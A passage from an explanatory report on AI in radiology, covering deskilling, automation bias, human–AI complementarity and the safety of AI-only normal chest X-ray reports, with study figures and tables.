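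The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect might be real but fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case, it could persist in a radiology department that uses AI every day. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest change, because some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

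Radiology has no comparable evidence yet. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a case study of a Swedish hospital, treats the extent of the problem in radiology as an open question.

If AI reports clearly normal films without a radiologist, nobody needs to stay alert while checking them. But radiologists would still need the skill to read them, because a department might have to switch the AI off after a fault and return all of its films to radiologists at once.

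### Readers left with the hard cases

The radiologists would also have a worklist without routine cases. Mohammad Hossein Mehrizi, who studies how experts work with technology at Leiden University Medical Center, thinks this would be bad for attention. AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing* reports his argument that routine tasks "flex your attention muscles" and provide pauses in which attention can recover.

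Research on rare targets suggests that such a list would also have an advantage. In the mammography example, removing everything the AI had cleared would leave about 275 mammograms, of which 27 would show cancer. Prevalence would rise from 0.6% to about 10%, so readers would probably miss fewer of those cancers but raise more false alarms. The change would be much smaller in the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, where removing the 283 that the AI had cleared would raise the share of abnormal films from 30% to 41%. A harder list could tire readers more and still make them more likely to find abnormalities. Departments would have to measure which effect was larger.

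The risk is greater for trainees, because they don't yet know what normal looks like. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) argues that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. Trainees learn the harmless variations in healthy chests by seeing a great many of them, and the AI would take over the most typical cases.

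The evidence from colonoscopy is mildly reassuring. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures. But the sample is very small, and doctors who train with AI in colonoscopy still examine every patient. With AI-only reporting, trainees would never see the films the AI had cleared unless someone showed them.

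This should be fairly easy to fix, since the films stay in the hospital's archive. A department could have each trainee report several hundred cleared films, including some of the AI's known mistakes, and then review the answers.

### Ways to keep readers attentive

Researchers have tested one remedy most directly on clinicians, which is to ask readers for their opinion before they see the AI's. It has done little to stop them from following wrong advice. In the Milan study, radiologists dropped a correct opinion in about a third of cases. Asking first may still make readers search the whole image before they see the AI's opinion. In the Swedish screening trial, according to Conti and colleagues, readers looked at each mammogram without the AI's marks and then with them. The trial had good results, but no group saw the marks from the start, so it can't show whether the order mattered.

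Reading first also gives up most of the time that AI could save. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer.

Showing the AI's confidence would probably help little with cleared films, because the AI clears only films with reassuring scores. The wording of its message may matter more. *The message matters* reports laboratory experiments in which people missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only to warn of possible cancer. A hospital could easily try this by no longer displaying the word "normal", although readers would soon learn that no warning meant the AI had cleared the film.

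Another approach is to insert test cases with known answers, so that targets are less rare. Much of the evidence comes from simulated baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 2% of bags contained a target. Every so often, people saw a burst of 40 bags, half of which contained targets, and learned whether their answers were right. They missed no more targets among the ordinary bags than in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms. Later studies tried bursts on professional baggage screeners and on cytologists, who look for cancer in cervical smears. Both groups became more willing to report a target and got better at telling targets from harmless objects or cells. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so a reader would need bursts throughout the day.

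Chen and Howe tried to make the effect last by adding test images continuously, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Their volunteers were not clinicians and looked for letters or artificial tumours. A single observer with test images found more targets than the usual pair of observers without them, but also raised more false alarms, and was not clearly better at distinguishing images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe decided they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

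Test cases are more promising as a way to measure attention. Adding 45 cancers a year, just under one a week, to the cleared mammograms in the example would raise the prevalence only to 1%, which probably wouldn't change what the reader expects. But it would give the reader 15 times as many chances to learn from a mistake. If the reader caught about 70% of the test cancers, a year's results would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 13 percentage points.

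Evans and colleagues showed that a working hospital can use test cases, although they had to invent patient details and keep the results out of the official records. Bainbridge warned against faking computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system. A department could reduce that risk by telling readers about the test cases in advance and identifying each one as soon as they have reported it.

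Limits on session length come from research on people monitoring machines, whose attention failed after 20 to 30 minutes. At 10.8 seconds a film, a radiologist could view about 167 cleared chest X-rays in half an hour, so the earlier session of 283 films would need a break in the middle. A break is easy to add, but the half-hour limit is only a guess for radiology, because searching an image is more active than watching a dial.

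Research on automation also supports handing the task back to people from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as a well-understood way to prevent complacency. A radiology department could mix some cleared films back into the ordinary worklist, as Nash and colleagues suggest, or switch the AI off for some sessions, as van de Sande and colleagues suggest. In the Polish study, however, doctors regularly worked without AI, and their detection rate on those days still fell. If the AI caused that fall, time without it is not enough to keep people careful.

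Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit clinicians' performance with and without AI separately, because a good tool could hide a decline in its users' skills. For individual feedback, AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises trainees to write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, these notes would show where the trainee and the tool tend to disagree.

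Such a log would leave out the cancers that both the reader and the AI missed. Breast screening programmes can find many of these by reviewing interval cancers. A programme that screened 50,000 women a year would have about 30 AI-missed cancers to show all its readers, rather than the three that each might see alone. Chest X-ray departments would have to build something similar by linking normal reports to patients' later scans and cancer diagnoses.

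## Is a clinician with AI more accurate than AI alone?

A clinician who misses many of the AI's mistakes might still improve on its work overall, and decision support is based on the assumption that clinicians do. Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. This is a harder test than the usual one, which is only whether clinicians do better with AI than without it.

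### What the pair needs

A clinician and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone only if they make different mistakes and the clinician can tell whose answer to accept. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, radiologists' errors often come from fatigue or distraction, and the AI's often come from unfamiliar images or missing context, so their errors overlap only partly.

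*AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives an idea of the possible gain from combining the two. It reports that the AI found 84.6% of the aneurysms on CT scans, including 55 that radiologists had missed, while radiologists found 71.8%. But radiologists' findings were more often correct (92.7%, against 78.2% for the AI). These percentages fit a total of 195 aneurysms, which gives the following counts.

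| Whose findings count | Aneurysms found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists only | 140 | 11 |
| AI only | 165 | 46 |
| Anything either one found | 195 | up to 57 |
| Radiologists, plus the AI's correct extra findings | 195 | 11 |

To reach the last row, a radiologist would have to accept the AI's 55 correct extra findings, reject up to 46 false ones, and keep their own findings of the 30 aneurysms the AI missed. The inexperienced readers in the earlier aneurysm study struggled to reject false alarms. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) presents the results as support for using AI alongside radiologists, but the benefit depends on how well radiologists can tell the AI's correct findings from its false ones. The total of 195 seems to exclude any aneurysm that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

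Pooling opinions can avoid some of this sorting. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of humans and AI models were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AI models, because their errors tended to cancel out. However, the cases were written descriptions, and a radiology department can rarely spare several people for one scan.

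### The pattern across 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or AI alone by 0.23.

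The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the pair outperformed the human by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. In an example from Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the bird task, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. On the review task, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

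If the same is true in radiology, adding a clinician would make a weak AI more accurate and a strong one less accurate. But results varied greatly between experiments, many of which were not medical. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the pair, because it uses whichever member scored higher in that experiment, which depends partly on luck.

People might also do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the same studies and reports that most never told participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI pairs seemed to do better in the studies that gave this feedback, but confirming this would require an experiment that varies the feedback. Radiologists often get little feedback on films they have called normal.

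### How radiologists weigh the AI's opinion

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested all three arrangements with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They first released the paper in 2023, and one of them, Rajpurkar, later argued for role separation. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five chest specialists supplied the reference answers. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

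The AI, a 2019 research model that was given only the image, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.85, which means it would score a random abnormal film higher than a random normal one 85% of the time. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction and a radiologist's opinion as well as possible reached 0.88, so each added useful information. But when radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the predictions without becoming more accurate on average, and the radiologists took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

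Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist revises the odds that a finding is present:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds before)

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. A radiologist who weighed everything correctly would have *b* (the weight on the AI's evidence) and *d* (the weight on the radiologist's own estimate) both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave far too little weight to the AI. For example, if a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by 10, the chance should rise to 71%, but with these weights it rises only to about 35%.

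The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had read. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and the AI gives a 30% chance of disease. If a real abnormality of that kind usually gets a higher score, 30% should reassure the radiologist rather than add to the concern. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while the model implies that they should have lowered them. Their accuracy fell on these uncertain cases and rose when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, so their average accuracy barely changed.

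A radiologist can give a good AI too little weight across hundreds of films and still follow it on some of those where it is wrong. Underweighting is therefore compatible with the experiments on automation bias, in which wrong output misled readers badly. The results may also differ because the radiologists in Agarwal's study saw probabilities, which could be easier to discount than the word "normal".

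The effect of AI varied between radiologists, and 48% of them improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues analysed data from 140 radiologists in 2024 and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore can't count on a gain from giving the AI to its least experienced staff. Martin, in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

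*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which participants also gave AI advice too little weight, even though the AI was often more accurate than they were. They gave the advice more weight if they believed the AI was accurate.

A department could avoid these errors by having software combine the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided opinion. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that radiologists and an AI model each became more accurate with the other's support. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might slant their answers if they knew a formula would determine the final decision. The radiologist would also still have to read every film, so the arrangement could improve accuracy but would save little time.

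### Lung clots in daily practice

Hospital records are more favourable to the clinician with AI. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, describes 32,501 CT scans at Northwell Health, a US hospital group, that software from the AI company Aidoc had checked for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists and the AI agreed on 97.8% of them. An earlier report on the same work, AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, says that the radiologists knew the AI's result and that the AI was right in 23% of the disagreements. The radiologists must have been right in the other 77%, since each scan either showed a clot or didn't.

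At those rates, the radiologists and the AI disagreed on about 715 scans. The radiologists were right on about 550 of these and the AI on about 165. Scans on which they agreed don't affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong. Radiologists with AI were therefore right on about 385 more scans than the AI alone, or 1.2% of the total. This assumes that whoever settled the disagreements did so correctly. The software also dates from 2021 to 2023, and a newer version might make fewer errors for radiologists to correct.

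Radiologists may also correct the AI less as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI to detect lung clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or checked the scans less carefully.

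### AI-drafted reports

Drafting a report involves creating something, unlike choosing between "clot" and "no clot". Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI pairs with the better of the human or the AI working alone, and found that pairs had better results on creation tasks than on decision tasks. That difference was statistically significant, but the pairs' average gain on creation tasks was not.

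The largest recent test was of First Read, Aidoc's software for drafting reports, which was still investigational in late 2026. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) carries the company's announcement of a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists reviewed reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

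That is a worthwhile improvement if it holds up, but Aidoc has a commercial interest in the result. If radiologists chose when to use the software, they may have used it on easier scans. The reviewers also judged finished reports, so they might have overlooked findings that the reports left out. More importantly for this question, comparing radiologists with and without First Read can't show whether they improved on its drafts.

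Other evidence suggests that radiologists can still improve considerably on AI drafts. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Harrison.ai, cites an independent 2025 evaluation of the company's earlier model. Participants rated the model's drafts clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. The gap was only about three percentage points in the chest X-ray study mentioned earlier.

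Drafts of CT reports can be much worse. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written reports with a fixed template that reports every scan as normal. Most of the CT models made a greater number of significant errors than the template, because they invented more findings than they correctly reported. Several chest X-ray models did better than the template. A radiologist who corrected the CT drafts would almost certainly improve them, but might do just as well starting from the template.

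Other studies of drafting offer information that hospitals would want, but they don't show whether the radiologist is more accurate than the draft. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a gain of nearly a quarter in reporting efficiency across 52,230 CT studies. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) had seven radiologists each read 50 abdominal CT scans to see how drafts affected their agreement on findings, their confidence and how demanding the work felt.

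### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from studies comparing different things.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, chest X-rays | Radiologists, AI, and radiologists with AI | AI beat 78% of radiologists, who gained nothing from it on average |
| AuntMinnie, lung clots | AI, and radiologists with AI | Radiologists with AI were right in 77% of disagreements |
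| O'Sullivan, aneurysms | Radiologists and AI | AI found more, with more false alarms |
| Imaging Technology News, First Read | Radiologists with and without AI | Fewer discrepancies with AI |
| *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, prostate MRI | Radiologists with and without AI | AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916 with AI |

Only the first two rows compare clinicians using AI with the AI alone. In the prostate study, AI helped 61 readers find more cancers with fewer false alarms across 360 scans. But if the AI's own AUC were 0.93, the readers would still be less accurate than the AI, even with its help. The same review concludes that evidence "strongly supports" collaboration over fully autonomous AI, but illustrates this with an experiment in which AI improved readers' performance, which doesn't show whether they outperformed the AI alone.

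In that experiment, 30 radiologists and trainees read 120 chest X-rays, and their improvement also depended on how good the AI was. A more accurate AI helps readers more, but they can then add less to its accuracy.

Reading the case before seeing the AI's prediction seems to matter less. In Agarwal's study, some radiologists read each film before seeing the prediction, while others saw the prediction from the start. The average effect on accuracy was similar either way.

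### Films the AI is confident about

AI-only normal reporting removes the radiologist only from films the AI would clear, so the comparison between a radiologist with AI and AI alone matters only for those films. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI assistance made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but that the AI alone was still more accurate. The gap partly reflects how they measured accuracy. A radiologist who gave a healthy patient a 10% chance of disease scored worse than an AI that gave 2%, although both would have called the film normal.

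In a second analysis, based on decisions instead of probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should check each case for cloudy areas in the lungs, given the AI's prediction and how serious a mistake would be. Even when they weighted missed findings so heavily that radiologists' time hardly mattered, the best policy left about 49% of cases to the AI alone and gave most of the rest to radiologists without AI. This supports dividing cases between radiologists and AI, but only for one finding at a time, whereas a normal report has to rule out many.

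In the lung-clot records, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of scans where it detected no clot. When radiologists overrode the AI and diagnosed a clot, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Many of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, in which case overriding the AI exposed patients to unnecessary treatment. But a treated clot can dissolve within a month, and patients who have a second scan aren't typical. Specialists could check the original diagnoses by re-reading those scans without knowing what either the radiologist or the AI had concluded.

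## How safe are AI-only normal reports on chest X-rays?

Researchers have mostly tested AI-only reporting by running the software on chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported. They count the X-rays it would have cleared and look for abnormalities it missed. The results vary widely, partly because the products differ and partly because the researchers chose different patients, thresholds and definitions of a normal X-ray.

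### Where to set the threshold

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues ran ChestLink on films from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen area. Three chest radiologists set the reference standard, judging 72% of the films abnormal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%, but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal films, a specificity of 28%. It would have reported 130 films as normal without a radiologist, ten of them wrongly. The radiologists had classed one of those ten as critical, although AuntMinnie quotes Plesner as saying the team found no film on which the software "made a major mistake". ChestLink was more useful for outpatients, clearing 11.6% of their films, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*.

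Plesner's team then tried several thresholds with a different product in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). The 1,961 patients came from four Danish hospitals, and two chest radiologists labelled 63% of the patients' films "remarkable", meaning they showed more than trivial findings. The software, made by Annalise.ai, looks for 124 findings, of which the company considers 39 unremarkable, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. For this study, the company combined the software's scores for the other 85 into one score per film, based on the most suspicious finding.

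| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared (of 730) | Remarkable films missed (of 1,231) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 |

Lowering the AI's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% lets it clear 165 more unremarkable films, but it also misses about 11 more remarkable ones. Lowering it again to 98.0% adds about as many misses but lets it clear only 41 more unremarkable films. On these figures, a department would have little reason to go below 99%.

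The trade-off exists because the software scores some healthy films as more suspicious than some diseased ones. For example, a nipple can cast a shadow like a tumour's, while a real tumour may be faint. To catch the faint tumour, a hospital has to set the threshold so low that many healthy films go to a radiologist too. This is why sensitivities above 99% have usually come with specificities of only 28% to 67%, the range that Nash and colleagues give. Low specificity is a fairly safe failure, since a radiologist reads those healthy films as before.

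The Danish team chose its thresholds on the same films it used to measure the results. A hospital has to choose a threshold before it sees its patients' films, and a setting that gave 99% sensitivity in Denmark might give 98% elsewhere.

### The same software with different patients

Suppose an AI with 99% sensitivity and 40% specificity reads 10,000 films, first at a hospital where 60% are abnormal and then at a clinic where 20% are.

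| | 60% abnormal | 20% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films missed | 60 | 20 |
| Normal films cleared | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| All films cleared | 1,660 | 3,220 |
| Share of cleared films that are wrong | 3.6% | 0.6% |

The clinic saves almost twice as much work with a third as many misses. This is a reason to start with GP-referred patients and outpatients, provided the software is as sensitive to their abnormalities, which may be subtler than those of inpatients.

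A mediocre tool can also look safe when most of the patients are healthy. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested Qure.ai's qXR on 522 GP and outpatient films from an NHS trust in the south of England. Five of the seven authors worked for Qure.ai. Two radiologists agreed on the correct answers and found only 64 films abnormal. The AI cleared 348 films, two-thirds of the total, and 99.4% of those were normal. Its specificity was 76%, but it missed two of the abnormal films, giving a sensitivity of only 96.9%. One of the missed films showed a faint shadow that turned out to be cancer. The other patient had a normal CT scan.

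A lower threshold would have caught both but reduced specificity to 52%. Kumar and colleagues calculated this afterwards, and catching all 64 abnormal films would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. A newer version of qXR did detect the cancer, which is encouraging but also means that results for one version may not apply to the next.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, includes a more extreme case. In an Indian study of about a million films, only 0.3% were abnormal, so 99.9% of the AI's normal calls were correct even though it missed a third of the abnormal films. A hospital comparing products should therefore ask for the sensitivity, and the number of abnormal films used to measure it, before it looks at the share of correct normal calls.

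### What counts as normal

The lack of an agreed definition of normal affects all of these figures. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this most clearly. The study used 1,670 films taken at two Dutch hospitals during two weeks in 2016. Three chest radiologists, who could see the original reports, graded each film as normal, clinically irrelevant, clinically relevant, urgent or critical. They classed calcium in the wall of the aorta as clinically irrelevant, an enlarged heart or an old rib fracture as clinically relevant, a possible tumour as urgent and a collapsed lung as critical.

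Lunit's AI scores ten abnormalities and wasn't designed to identify normal films, so the researchers treated a film as normal if its highest score was low enough. At a cautious threshold, the AI classified 314 films as normal, including 254 of the 479 that the radiologists called normal. The study's main result is that AI could remove half of normal films and 15% of the reporting workload. That workload includes bedside and children's films, which the AI didn't read. The time saved would probably be less than 15%, because normal films are quick to report.

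The radiologists' grades make it possible to score the same 314 decisions in three ways.

| Films that count as abnormal | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finding, including medical devices | 95.0% | 53.0% | 60 (19%) |
| Relevant, urgent or critical findings | 98.3% | 36.9% | 15 (4.8%) |
| Urgent or critical findings only | 99.2% | 27.0% | 4 (1.3%) |

A company could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 99% even though nearly one in five of the AI's normal reports was wrong. The specificity falls from row to row because more films with minor findings count as normal, and the AI flagged most of those. Schalekamp and colleagues pair the 99% sensitivity with the 53% specificity, but they could do so only by leaving films with lesser findings out of that calculation.

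None of the four urgent films showed a critical emergency, and the AI made a clearly dangerous mistake on only one. That film showed a mass at the root of the left lung, which all three radiologists graded as urgent and a CT scan confirmed. The researchers suspect the AI missed the mass because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. The other three films showed a known, stable nodule that looked like a lymph node on CT, a small cloudy patch that no CT scan confirmed, and possible minor scarring from tuberculosis.

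The results also depended on the AI's threshold. At the manufacturer's default setting, which is intended for finding disease, the AI would have cleared 753 films, including 92% of the normal ones. But it would have missed relevant or urgent findings on 109 films, compared with 15 at the cautious setting.

British studies have defined "normal" very differently. Kumar and colleagues called a film normal if the patient needed no further imaging or follow-up, which made 88% of their films normal. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays* tested qXR on 993 films from East Kent and counted a film as normal only if two radiologists independently said so. *Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays* (Dyer, Smith and colleagues, 2022) was stricter still, counting a film as abnormal if it was poorly taken or showed a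 medical device.

A strict definition sometimes protects patients. For example, if the image cuts off the top of a lung, the visible part may look healthy while the missing part contains a tumour. Other strict rules, such as counting a harmless extra rib as an error, probably protect nobody. The graded results in the Dutch study are more useful than any single definition because they let a hospital decide which findings it would accept missing.

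### Serious misses in larger studies

Serious misses are too rare for a study of a few hundred cleared films to measure well. Two much larger British studies come closer.

*AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs* (Kale, Vadera and colleagues, 2025) tested ChestLink on past films from Birmingham. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* gives results for 82,761 of them. The researchers used text-reading software to label the original clinicians' reports normal or abnormal, then compared ChestLink's decisions with those labels. ChestLink classed 9,821 films as normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality on 426 of these (4.3%), and the researchers judged 15 of those abnormalities clinically significant (0.15% of the films ChestLink classed as normal). In his interview with Oxipit, which covers a larger set of films, Kale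 says a consultant's review reduced the disagreements from 4% to 1%.

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, in which the AI read new films as they arrived but did not affect patients' care. Over 12 months, the Annalise software read 63,083 films and cleared 12,422 as normal, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%. According to software that read the radiologists' reports, radiologists had found an abnormality on about 750 of the cleared films. Of these, 412 were labelling errors by the report-reading software, and experts who reviewed the rest found 31 clinically significant misses.

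In the study by Storey and colleagues, the rate of significant misses was 0.25%, or one in 400, among the films the AI would have reported alone. The paper's figure of 0.05% is a share of all 63,083 films, most of which the AI would have sent to a radiologist.

Software from the British company Behold.ai has issued normal reports in clinical practice. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes its use on GP patients' films in Somerset and in Calderdale and Huddersfield. All five authors worked for the company. The AI returned its result in about seven seconds, and a radiologist then audited every film it had reported as normal, nearly always within 24 hours.

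Over six weeks, the two trusts sent 4,654 films. Smith and colleagues adjusted the thresholds afterwards so that the AI cleared 20% of them, or 930. The auditors found something abnormal on 36, including old rib fractures, harmless variations in anatomy and nine poor-quality images. The number fell to 22 under a definition closer to what the hospitals' own clinicians would report. The auditors considered none of the 36 clinically significant, but the list of significant findings did not include consolidation, the cloudiness that pneumonia causes. One radiologist did 84% of the audits and read only films that the AI had called normal, so automation bias could have led that radiologist to miss some errors.

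| Study | Films | Sensitivity | Specificity | Films cleared | Serious misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* | 1,529 | 99.1% | 28% | 130 | 1 critical |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, cautious threshold | 1,670 | 95.0% | 53% | 314 | 4 urgent |
| Kumar and colleagues | 522 | 96.9% | 76% | 348 | 1 cancer |
| Smith and colleagues | 4,654 | not measured | not measured | 930 | 0 |
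| AuntMinnie, Birmingham | 82,761 | about 99% | about 25% | 9,821 | 15 significant |
| Storey and colleagues | 63,083 | 97% | 35% | 12,422 | 31 significant |

The studies define a serious miss differently, and the rates in the smaller ones depend heavily on chance. The two large studies found reasonably similar rates of 1.5 and 2.5 serious misses per 1,000 cleared films. If ChestLink reported 600,000 English films a year, at the Birmingham rate it would miss a significant finding in about 900 patients.

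These two studies also help to show what a clinician's check adds and how long it takes. The researchers found the 46 serious misses because a clinician working without the AI had reported something the AI would have left out. A radiologist would have to read about 400 AI-cleared films to find one serious miss at the rate in the five-site trial, or about 650 at the rate in Birmingham. That would take about one and a half to two and a half hours at 13.1 seconds a film, the unaided viewing time measured in the study of 18,680 X-rays. If each film took a minute, including opening and signing, it would take about seven to 11 hours.

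That is a substantial benefit for the time spent. It would be smaller if seeing the AI's "normal" result first led radiologists to catch fewer of the misses, as the experiments on automation bias suggest it would. In the five-site trial, 57% of the films that the AI flagged were abnormal, so a department with a backlog is far more likely to help someone by reading a waiting flagged film than by re-reading a cleared one. The case for dropping the check is much weaker in a department that reports every film promptly.

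### Are the AI's misses worse than a radiologist's?

Radiologists miss many abnormalities too. In the 2023 Danish study, their routine reports identified only 72% of abnormal films and 93.5% of critical ones, compared with 99.1% and 99.8% for ChestLink. Some of that gap may be due to radiologists noticing findings, such as an old scar, that they didn't think were worth mentioning. That explanation is less convincing for critical findings.

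The comparison also favours the AI because ChestLink flagged 72% of normal films, a false-positive rate that would make a radiologist's reports useless. The 2024 Danish study made a fairer comparison by setting the AI to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%. The AI and the reports then each missed 158 abnormal films. A chest radiologist graded the misses without knowing whether they came from the AI or the reports.

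| Grade of missed finding | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

The AI missed almost twice as many critical findings as the radiologists, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Plesner suggested this may be because only the radiologists knew the patient's situation. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a 67-year-old woman whose tumour resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist sent her for a CT scan, while the AI missed the tumour at the 98.0% setting but not at the stricter ones. In another case, a radiologist overlooked a 30-year-old woman's enlarged lymph nodes, which the AI flagged at every setting.

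No hospital would let an AI report alone at 87.2% sensitivity. When the researchers raised its sensitivity to 95.4% or more, the AI missed no more critical findings than the radiologists' reports did. The AI's typical miss may be worse than a radiologist's, but a strict threshold can compensate by making misses much rarer.

Even this doesn't show that AI-only reporting would reduce the total number of misses. Suppose the AI flags a film with a tumour that a radiologist would overlook. The film still goes to a radiologist, so the AI's high sensitivity helps the patient only if the flag makes the radiologist look harder. A flag that appears on 80% of films, as in the five-site trial, is a weak prompt to do so. On the films the AI clears, AI-only reporting can only add misses, because no radiologist reads them. It could still reduce misses indirectly if radiologists used the time saved to read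 the other films more carefully.

The useful comparison is therefore between the AI and a radiologist on the films that the AI clears. Dyer and colleagues, who all worked for Behold.ai, provide data for a rough comparison. Two radiologists independently read each of 4,060 films from nine NHS hospital sites, and a third settled any disagreement. The AI cleared 751 films and missed an abnormality on 28 of them. Its sensitivity was 98.7% and its specificity was about 40%. On each of the 28, one of the first two radiologists had also called the film normal.

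Dyer and colleagues conclude that the AI's misses were subtle or debatable, which seems right, because the AI called none of the more than 1,700 films normal on which both radiologists had recognised an abnormality. They also say that the AI outperformed the radiologists, because 96% of its normal calls were correct compared with 89% of theirs, but the AI made that call only on the films that were easiest for it, while the radiologists had to decide on all of them. Exactly one of the two radiologists was right about each of the 28 abnormal films the AI missed, so a single radiologist would have caught 14 of them on average. About 14 findings would therefore have been lost if no radiologist had read the 751 films the AI called normal. They may have been minor, since the AI's misses included a curved spine and a nodule 2 millimetres wide.

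The benefits and risks would not fall evenly on patients. The AI in this study cleared 51% of films from patients aged 18 to 30, but only 11% from those in their sixties and 0.2% from those in their eighties. A radiologist would still read nearly all films from older people, who are more likely to have lung cancer. The share cleared also varied between hospitals, from 3.5% to 31%.

### The pooled estimate

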